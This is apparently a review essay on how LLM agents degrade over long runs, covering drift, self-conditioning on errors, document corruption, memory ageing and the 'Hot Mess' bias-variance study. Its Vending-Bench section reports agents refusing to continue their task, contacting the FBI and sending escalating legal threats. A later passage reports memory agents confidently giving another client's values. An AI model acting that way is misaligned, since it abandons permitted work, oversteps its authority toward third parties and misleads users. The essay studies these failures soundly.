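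*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) connects the states that conversations settle into with persona drift. It discusses an explanation in which training only partly defines the assistant's character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. In this explanation, when the model has no human partner, its character moves toward whatever mode training reinforced most. This drift resembles the movement toward attractors in chains of retold stories.

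In Li and colleagues' experiment, each model gradually took on its partner's instruction, which suggests how the two copies could come to agree. Lu and colleagues produced a mystical style by pushing models away from the assistant end. That style resembles the spiritual conversations, but they tested other models, so the connection is only a guess. Models that talk to each other don't always come to agree. *Attractor States* cites work from 2024 in which instructions to debate made personas less stable in groups of models.

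### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. At each turn, they used KL divergence to measure how far a model's next-word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user increasingly asked for a casual tone and personal stories. In another, it played a customer dealing with a shop or an airline. The runs lasted about eight to ten turns.

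Divergence fluctuated but did not rise steadily. In the customer task, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6–12%, and a judge model's ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Reminders are useful whether or not drift levels off.

To test for a pull back toward a stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t),

where D(t) is the divergence at turn t. If b is negative, high values tend to be followed by falls, and the stable level is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, which gives a level of 14.8.

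However, a negative b is weak evidence of such a pull. If the divergence were pure noise around a fixed value, with no connection between one turn and the next, a high value would still usually be followed by a lower one, because most values are lower. b would then be −1 on average, and the fitted line would explain half of the variation in the changes. For Llama 70B, b was −1.05 and the line explained 49%. For GPT-4.1 compared with itself, the figures were −0.96 and 49%. Both results are what we would expect if the models weren't drifting at all. A high constant divergence may just mean that Llama and GPT-4.1 write differently from the first turn.

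The test can also miss a real decline. If divergence rose by 0.5 per turn indefinitely, with random noise of about 4 units, the expected b over eight turns would still be about −0.94. The rise would be hard to see in eight turns, but it would add 50 units over 100 turns. One fitted value also contradicts the theory. With reminders, b for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which would multiply any distance from the supposed stable level by 1.44 each turn, so the divergence would swing more and more widely. With so few turns, this is probably noise too.

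Much longer runs could show whether drift levels off or continues. An experimenter could keep the user's pressure constant and compare average divergence over turns 11–20, 21–40, 41–80 and 81–160. The later averages should agree if drift levels off and keep rising if it continues. The pressure has to stay constant because, as Lu and colleagues found, a model's position depends heavily on the latest message.

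Starting runs from different points would better test whether drift settles at a single stable level. If it does, a run that begins with a badly drifted history should end up at the same level as one that begins with a clean history. Menon and colleagues came close to this test when they had models take over an existing history. GPT-5.1 returned to its assigned goal, as expected if the stable level is near zero, while Qwen3-235B mostly moved further from the goal after inheriting the same history. Ten steps are too few to tell whether Qwen would eventually have turned back.

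## Agents that work for many steps or many sessions

A model that takes over a drifted run may keep drifting, and something similar can happen with an agent's own mistakes. After a few hundred steps, most of an agent's context is its own earlier work, including any wrong totals or misread emails. Agents also leave mistakes outside the context, in the files they edit and in the notes they carry into later sessions. (A session here is one run in a series that shares the same files or memory.)

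### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent can fail a long task because it plans badly, lacks knowledge, or carries out a good plan badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

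Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so a correct addition to a wrong total counted as correct. Their score therefore excludes inherited errors, which complicate Mittal's measure of accuracy per step.

Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. The accuracy of single updates also fell as the turns went on, so the compounding of a constant error rate does not fully explain the decline. The models could look up numbers, or add pairs of numbers, almost perfectly for long stretches, but they did poorly when they had to do both and keep track of the total.

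The decline could come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, although the context stayed the same length, and they call this effect self-conditioning. Planting the errors matters because in an ordinary run, a model that is bad at a particular list of numbers will make many mistakes both early and late, even if the early ones don't cause the late ones.

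Self-conditioning is probably the same effect that makes a casual reply more likely after several others.

How much harm this does depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that a model's error rate is e₀ after a clean history and rises by b times the share of wrong answers in its history. In the long run the error rate settles where e = e₀ + b × e, which gives

e = e₀ / (1 − b).

With e₀ at 1%, the error rate levels off at 2% if b is 0.5 and at 10% if b is 0.9. The planted-error test in effect measures b, the slope of the error rate against the share of planted errors. Real curves may not be straight, but the formula shows why a small weakness of this kind may be harmless while a strong one ruins a long run.

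### What size and reasoning change

Larger models kept correct totals for many more turns, even though the small ones handled a single turn almost perfectly. When the history contained no errors, three models with more than 200 billion weights (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect at turn 100. But all three showed self-conditioning, with accuracy falling as the number of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including bad ones.

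Training a model to reason made a bigger difference. At turn 100, the accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn.

Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps did not have the same effect, and neither did asking models to check their previous total before each update. The Gemma models improved at first, but checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

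Reasoning also let models do more in one reply. The researchers measured how many words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. The maximum was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, failed with four words, while its reasoning counterpart R1 could handle more than 100.

The models date from 2025, and the planted-error test covered only one family of reasoning models. The result is still encouraging for current agents because it suggests that developers can train self-conditioning away, but it would be risky to assume that they have done so for every kind of work. An agent's mistakes in a real task are harder to ignore than a wrong total, because they also change its files, its plan and its account of what it has already tried.

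Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three more realistic benchmarks by reading another group's annotations of failed runs. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But annotations can't show whether an agent that repeats a useless search is copying its own mistake or simply has no better idea.

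### Doubling the number of steps

Planting errors requires control over the history. A simpler test is to check whether doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, as it should at a constant error rate. Qwen2.5-72B failed this test between 8 and 16 links in Mittal's chain-following task, and the results with 4 and 8 links allow the same comparison for eight models. (A ninth, Llama-3.2-1B, never succeeded at any length.)

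| Model | Success with 4 links | Predicted with 8 links | Measured with 8 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 53% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 47% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 53% | 28% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 87% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | under 1% | 13% |

Seven of the eight models did worse than a constant error rate predicts. There were apparently only 15 trials per cell, since every percentage is a multiple of one fifteenth, but this leaves some doubt only about Llama-3.1-8B. Its 11 successes in 15 trials with 4 links could come from a true rate as low as 48%. That would predict 23% with 8 links, and one or fewer successes in 15 would then occur about one time in nine. For GPT-4o-mini, even a true rate of only 82% with 4 links would predict 67% with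 8 links, and the chance of three or fewer successes in 15 would then be below one in a thousand.

These agents became less reliable as the chain got longer. A mixture of easy and hard chains can't explain the shortfall, because it would make the success rate on longer chains higher than predicted. For example, if half the chains were certain to succeed and half were certain to fail, the success rate would be 50% at both lengths, compared with the 25% predicted for the longer chains.

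The reason for the decline is less clear. In 21% of all runs in Mittal's study, the agent produced at least one output that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer tasks. An agent that gets the format of its commands wrong needs a different fix from one that loses its place in the chain. Oddly, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% with 4 links to 33% with 16.

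Mittal presents the results as a "geometric law", meaning the p^n rule with a constant p. That curve fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but Mittal compared it only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, not with a curve in which p slowly falls. The models are also older. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the kind of reasoning training that protected Qwen3 from planted errors, and by default it answers without reasoning first. The table is good evidence that models degrade over many steps, but it doesn't show how much the agents of late 2026 still do.

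### Clearing the history

If old mistakes cause new ones, deleting old text should help. It did in Sinha and colleagues' task, where Gemma 3 12B kept accurate totals for longer when the researchers removed all but the most recent turns. But deleting text is unusually safe in that task, because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

Mittal found the opposite on three other tasks. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 when the context held the full history, and by about 0.50 when the history was shortened. He concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, lowers the odds of success. However, shortening the history also removed some of the agent's earlier work, which the agent may have needed. The experiment therefore shows that crude deletion is harmful, but not whether a long context is harmful too.

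*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis tasks, examined a related kind of reset by clearing the agent's working environment once, partway through the task. This improved later accuracy on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and reduced it on tasks where the agent had been doing well. The reason may be that a reset destroys both good and bad intermediate results. But the researchers grouped the tasks by their accuracy in runs without a reset, then used those same runs as the baseline for measuring the reset's effect. Some tasks land in the lowest group through bad luck and would improve on any second attempt, so part of the pattern would appear even if resets had no effect.

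In the same benchmark, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on. They had already explored the data and increasingly relied on what they had built. This is efficient if the early work was sound, but it gives agents fewer chances to notice errors in that work.

### Damage that stays in a document

A fresh context doesn't remove a mistake that is already in the file. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such mistakes with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. They tested 19 models on real documents, mostly 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

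Checking edits in 52 fields by hand would take many experts, so the researchers used pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. The model then receives those files in a new session and merges them back into one, in order of date. A perfect model would return the original document. After each round trip, a program written for that type of document compares the result with the original. For recipes, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it.

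Each test consisted of ten round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives the average score out of 100 for some of the models. The last column is the score that would result if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Constant damage would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
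| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 0 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was half. The document got worse over successive edits, but the model was no worse at the twentieth edit than at the first, because every edit began with an empty context. Nothing in a new session showed that earlier edits had damaged the document.

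The damage also slowed down over time. Some documents are easy and survive every round, while fragile ones lose most of what they can lose early. The tasks also repeat, because most documents came with fewer than ten pairs of instructions. But when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 and showed no sign of levelling off.

Between 81% and 97% of the loss, depending on the model, came from single round trips that each lost 10 points or more, although the averages make the decline look gradual. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs. Its average loss of 19 points reflects large failures that took about 43 points from each of those runs, plus smaller losses that averaged fewer than 3 points across all runs. Better models had large failures later and less often, but they were not noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

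Weak models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the strongest mostly altered it. The researchers counted elements such as ingredients before and after, and treated any drop in the count as deletion and the rest of the damage as alteration. The stronger models' errors are rarer but harder for a user to catch. Someone who knows that a recipe has 12 ingredients may notice that three are missing, but is less likely to notice that the amount of butter is wrong.

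Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 under several conditions. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing related but irrelevant files from the context raised its score from 71.5 to 77.8. The benefit was only 0.4 points after the first two edits, so a short test would have missed it. Tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered the score to 68.3, and three older GPT models also did worse with them. The researchers used a basic set-up, and specialised editing agents might do better. Tools should help most when the agent only has to change one line of a file, but these tasks required restructuring whole documents.

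That design makes DELEGATE-52 a harsher test than much ordinary editing, because nobody looked at the document between edits and most people don't reorganise a file 20 times in a row. It may also be too lenient, because two errors can cancel out when an edit is reversed. The results vary widely by field. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with almost no damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard for reliable delegation, a score of at least 98 after 20 edits, in 11 of the 52 fields. Progress has also been quick, with 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. A sensible precaution is to keep the original and compare each new version with it, rather than with the previous version.

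### Running a vending machine

When an agent runs a business, its mistakes accumulate in the accounts and the stock as well as in its context. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices, and tell a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could store notes.

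In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Each part of the job is easy, but results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Every model had runs in which it stopped doing the job properly.

Many breakdowns began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent assumed that the goods would be there that morning, though they might arrive later in the day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. A person would have waited and checked again, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily fee continued, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI, and it later refused to go on, saying that the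 business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second.

o3-mini failed in a duller way. It began to describe its tool commands in ordinary sentences instead of issuing them, and did so for about 1,300 messages. That looks a lot like self-conditioning, since every failed command added another example of the wrong format to the context. The legal threats fit the same description. Nobody planted or removed errors in these runs, though, so the link is only plausible. Recovery was also possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and stopped working, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

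Backlund and Petersson checked whether the breakdowns happened because the context filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the history reached 30,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after that point, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before it. Across all nine, the correlation between the two days was 0.167.

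With only nine data points, a correlation that small is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. Sonnet's 51 days are more informative because its context had stopped growing long before sales ended, so further growth can't have caused the breakdown. Forgetting could have caused it, because each new message pushes out an old one once the history is full. But GPT-4o mini did worse when the researchers gave it a longer history, which counts against forgetting as the main cause.

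The models in this study are from 2024 and early 2025. Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, has since made the test harder. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a related benchmark, reports that Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year and that its Arena version has several agents competing, each with one machine. The original benchmark remains useful mainly for its records of how runs fail. They show that an agent can misread its situation once and then act on the mistake for weeks, even when a single inventory check would reveal it.

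### Memory that carries over between sessions

Agents that work for months can't keep everything in one context, so they rely on notes and stored conversations from earlier sessions. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how such memories deteriorate. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so any decline must come from the stored text or how the agent uses it.

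They distinguish four ways an agent can "age". Compression is the loss of details when the agent shortens its notes. A coding agent that condenses months of work into one summary may drop the exact version of a library it depends on. Interference happens when the right fact is still stored but the agent retrieves a similar one instead, as when an assistant with many clients looks up one client's budget and finds another's. Revision failures happen when the agent doesn't properly update a fact that has changed. A planning assistant may keep avoiding a food after the user has dropped the restriction. Maintenance failures follow a change to the system itself, such as a new model taking over notes that an older one wrote.

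The main experiments ran for 50 sessions, with about 122,000 tokens of conversation in total, and asked factual questions at ten points from session 8 onward. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems in six settings, such as software planning and household organisation. These are the losses for five of the systems with GPT-6 Luna, the newest GPT model in the study, in percentage points:

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
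|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores raw conversations and searches them | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| Model keeps its own notes | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Running summary | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Repeatedly consolidated notes | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| SimpleMem (extracts facts, then searches them) | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |

The compression column gives the share of facts missing from memory at the end, and the interference column gives the fall in accuracy on the facts that remain. Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an outdated value. Maintenance is the extra loss of stored facts after the model changed at session 30, compared with a run that kept the same model.

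Storing everything avoids compression but makes search harder as similar material accumulates. Rewriting the notes keeps changed facts current but can erase facts that haven't changed. Zhu and colleagues stress that no system was best on all four measures, but their results are more encouraging than that suggests. SimpleMem never lost more than 11 points on any measure with GPT-6 Luna, or more than 6 with Claude Haiku 5.5. With Haiku 5.5, an agent that kept its own notes lost at most 4. These figures measure losses from an earlier level, and a system that starts badly has less to lose, so they aren't a full ranking. Still, severe ageing seems to result from particular designs rather than being inevitable for long-lived agents.

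A better model improves only the parts of the job that the model performs. For agents that kept their own notes, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna cut the compression loss from 76 points to 9. For the system that searches raw conversations, the interference loss was 37 points with either model, because the search determines which passages the model sees. A newer model can also make an agent's memory worse. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over consolidated notes from Haiku 4.5, the notes lost an extra 64 points' worth of facts. Haiku 5.5 rewrites that kind of memory much more drastically, and its way of rewriting soon replaced Haiku 4.5's.

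To find the faulty part, the researchers asked the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent used its own memory and search. In the second, an ideal search picked the relevant items from the agent's memory. In the third, the agent received the relevant passages from the original conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy in these conditions is 55%, 75% and 95%. Better search would add 20 points and better note-taking another 20. The model would lose the remaining 5 points by failing to use evidence it was given.

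Users may not notice these failures. In the system that searches raw conversations, the agent rarely admitted that it didn't know, and as the history grew, it more often gave a value that belonged to someone else. The test may exaggerate this problem, because the researchers told the agent to give only a value, which discourages it from expressing doubt. But the test's direct questions also made it too easy. When the researchers replaced them with requests that depend on a stored fact without asking for it, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the systems they tested.

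The agents failed to answer some questions even when the whole history was in the context. The answers to these questions were not stated in any single message, such as how many times a value had changed. An agent that will need a count should therefore update it as it goes instead of reconstructing it from old conversations.

### Tasks in sequence without a reset

Most benchmarks give the agent a clean start for every task, but a working assistant often carries its history, files and mistakes into the next one. Voss (2026) describes a study of how this affects reliability, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, in which Romain Froger and colleagues turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks without resets. Agents that scored well on separate tasks did noticeably worse in these sequences. Voss gives no figure for the drop, and the study was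 still under review in December 2026.

Carrying state forward can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared research agents that kept their state between tasks with agents that started fresh. Each of the five agents converged on a solution faster on average when it kept its state, mostly because it reached a first working version sooner. No agent had an advantage after the researchers controlled for that head start and for the quality of the first version. Keeping state also did not consistently improve the final results.

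Both findings make sense if a history contains useful knowledge as well as old errors and clutter. An agent that has learned how a code base is organised saves time on the next bug, but if it has misunderstood the code base, it carries that mistake forward. Whether the history helps depends on how much the tasks have in common and how well the agent worked before. In the research tasks, the gains in search were larger later in the sequence for one group of synthetic tasks, but they varied between types of task, and more history was not always better.

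To address this, Froger and colleagues train agents under the same conditions. Ordinary reinforcement learning for agents scores tasks separately, so a model gets little practice working in a context that still contains material from earlier tasks. In sequential reinforcement learning, their method, the agent works through whole sequences of tasks and can learn how its earlier actions affect later ones. Voss reports that this made agents more reliable in continuous use, including on kinds of task that were not in the training. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models trained with reward to reason no longer copied the errors in their history.

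## Whether failures become more random with longer reasoning and larger models

An agent that fails at a long task may fail the same way on every attempt or differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure dominates as models reason for longer and grow larger. They found that failures become more random with longer reasoning, while size has no consistent effect. They infer that future AI failures may be more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. The correlation between longer reasoning and more random failures holds up fairly well, but the inference about future systems goes far beyond the experiments.

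### Dividing error into bias and variance

The study uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a model answers one question many times, and each answer scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, its average score and its average squared error are both 0.2. The squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average score and a perfect 0, is 0.04. The remaining 0.16 is variance, the average squared distance between each score and the average score.

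Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, which is 0.8 in this example. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

Error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, can rise even when a model makes fewer errors and its answers vary less. For example, a model with an error of 0.20 and a variance of 0.08 has an error-incoherence of 0.4, while a better model with an error of 0.10 and a variance of 0.06 has an error-incoherence of 0.6.

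In the classical use of the formula, researchers retrain a model many times, and variance measures how much the resulting models differ. Hägele and colleagues instead took repeated samples from one fixed model. For science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples before each question, sampling three answers for each of ten sets of examples. Their variance on these questions therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

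### Longer reasoning

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tests were GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (real programming problems, where automatic tests check the agent's code) and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. In most tests, they sampled at least 30 answers per question.

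When the researchers sorted the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, or by its number of actions, error-incoherence rose with length in every test. Among the Qwen3 models, the rise was almost the same at every size, even though the larger models got more answers right. Some safety questions were open-ended and had no correct answer from which to measure bias, so the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The answers generally differed more when the reasoning was longer.

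Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain all of this. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence, while accuracy was about the same in both halves. The same was true of coding agents that took more actions than usual on a given task.

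This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the randomness. A model that detects a problem with its first idea may reason for longer and also be more likely to reach a different answer. Some questions may allow only one plausible short argument but several plausible long ones, in which case the pattern would reflect the questions as much as the model.

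The closest thing to a causal experiment varied the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that controls how much a model reasons. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so making a model reason for longer doesn't seem to make its failures more random by itself. Unusually long reasoning is still a useful warning that another attempt might give a different answer.

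*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more specific cause. It separates agents that lose track of information from early in the context, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that understand the situation but weigh their values wrongly. The post predicts that the first kind causes most of the rise in randomness with length, and proposes testing this by repeating the key information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. The test would be worth running, but the post reports no results. The third kind is also a poor example of randomness, because a model with a wrong value would tend to make the same wrong choice each time, which is bias.

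### Combining several answers

If errors are mostly variance, averaging several attempts should remove many of them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. As expected in theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same.

For the model with an error of 0.20 and a variance of 0.08, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance to 0.02. The squared bias would still be 0.12, so the error would fall to 0.14 and error-incoherence to about 0.14. Averaging works well for questions, which are easy to ask again, but it can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a customer's files.

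### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the harder questions. Error-incoherence on the hardest group also rose with size for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

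The grouping itself may have contributed to the rise. Longer reasoning is correlated with more variable answers, so the questions on which the largest model reasoned longest may be ones on which that model's answers were unusually variable. Choosing the questions by the length of a different model's reasoning would avoid this. The effect may be small, because models of different sizes tend to reason longest about the same questions.

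Two other kinds of evidence in the study suggest more clearly that larger or smarter systems are less coherent, but neither measures how a fixed language model's answers vary when someone repeats a question.

In the first, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. They started each network at 4,096 different points, let it take 2,048 steps and recorded where it ended up. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this as the networks learning the right goal before learning to pursue it reliably.

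But the networks always chose their most probable output, so each would have taken the same path from the same starting point. Variance here means that different starting points led to different end points. That is a reasonable measure of unreliability, but not of randomness from one attempt to the next. The small networks' bias is also a poor model of a wrong goal, because they missed the target through lack of ability.

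The second is a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how far their behaviour serves a single consistent set of goals. The coherence raters didn't know the hypothesis, and they tended to give low ranks to entities the other group ranked as intelligent.

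With 11 raters, this is mainly evidence about how people use the two words. A simple organism may seem coherent because it does few things. One reply to Sohl-Dickstein's original essay *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* argues that the danger depends more on how much influence a system has over its surroundings. A large company can pursue many conflicting projects and still outcompete a small one with a single aim.

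### A ratio that rises with accuracy

The most serious technical criticism came in October 2026, when *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) showed that error-incoherence tends to rise when a model becomes more accurate, even if its answers also become more consistent.

The study's main results for multiple-choice questions measure error with KL divergence and average the model's answers with a geometric mean. When each answer is a single letter, this average puts nearly all the weight on the most common answer. If m is the share of samples with the most common answer and g is the share with the correct one, then

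error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g).

Whenever the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the ratio is 1, however rarely the model gets the question wrong. Graham and colleagues ran the study's own code on invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options:

| The nine answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One correct, eight giving the same wrong option | 0.125 |
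| Four correct, three giving one wrong option and two giving the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |

A majority vote would correct the error in the first row, so that row makes sense if the aim is to find such errors. But the model in the first row is no more random than the one in the second. The third row is harder to defend, because a model that slightly favours the right answer scores higher than one that spreads its answers evenly.

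The effect carries over to whole sets of questions, where the measure is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose that two models answer ten questions ten times each:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, with the same answer | 4 | 1 |
| Other questions | 6, each right 8 times in 10 | 9, each right 9 times in 10 |
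| Wrong samples | 52 | 19 |
| Samples that differ from its usual answer | 12 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The stronger model is more accurate and more consistent, yet its score is twice as high, mostly because it no longer repeats the same mistake on three of the questions.

Hägele and colleagues report similar results with squared error, but that measure has a milder form of the same problem. In the example with marks of 0 and 1, a model that is right with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. The study scored each automatic test of an agent's code this way.

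To test whether larger models really were less consistent, Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same model families: the entropy of the answers, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the usual answer, and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same happened on GPQA. Larger models in these families were therefore less random, although the share of their remaining errors that another attempt might fix sometimes rose.

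This criticism applies less to the finding about reasoning length. Models were generally less accurate on questions where they reasoned for longer, which should lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. When responses to the same question were split into a shorter and a longer half, accuracy was about the same in both. o3-mini may be an exception on the coding tasks. It solved a larger share of the tasks on which it took more actions, so accuracy may explain part of its rise in error-incoherence, which was the steepest of any model's.

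Wrong answer keys might also explain some of the fall in error-incoherence with model size on easy questions, though nobody has checked. The study assumes that the benchmarks contain no wrong keys. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer appears to make the same mistake every time. As larger models get more of the other questions right, the questions with wrong keys make up more of their apparent error, and error-incoherence falls.

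### Random errors with the same wrong answer

Error-incoherence can be high even when a model's wrong answers are all alike. If a model gives the correct answer six times in ten and the same wrong answer the other four times, the study's main formula counts all of the error as variance. Whether the model will fail on a given attempt is unpredictable, even though it fails the same way each time.

This helps reconcile the study with later work that seems to contradict it. For each question that a model sometimes failed, *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) measured the share of wrong samples that gave the most common wrong answer. The share was often 100%, and wrong answers were more concentrated in reasoning models. This measure excludes correct samples, so it and error-incoherence can both be high.

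Some failures are systematic. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems made by changing the numbers in templates, and found that particular numbers caused the same error again and again. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On such problems, taking the majority of several answers from the model would make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

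### From inconsistent answers to inconsistent goals

In a blog post about their study, Hägele and colleagues illustrate the failures they expect with an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They argue that if failures look like this, researchers should worry relatively less about a system that reliably pursues a goal nobody trained into it and more about flawed training goals.

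A high ratio is a poor measure of how much harm the consistent errors can do. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post from 2026, RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue a harmful goal. One of the researchers replied in the comments that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would be less consistent across copies of the model and over time. That is true if all errors do similar damage. But if an accounting agent makes 99 random typing errors and always sends one large payment to the wrong person, most of its errors are random even though the payment does the most damage.

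Answers can also vary while the goal stays the same. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A player who wants to win at rock, paper, scissors has to be unpredictable, and anyone who measured coherence by comparing choices rather than aims would judge that player incoherent.

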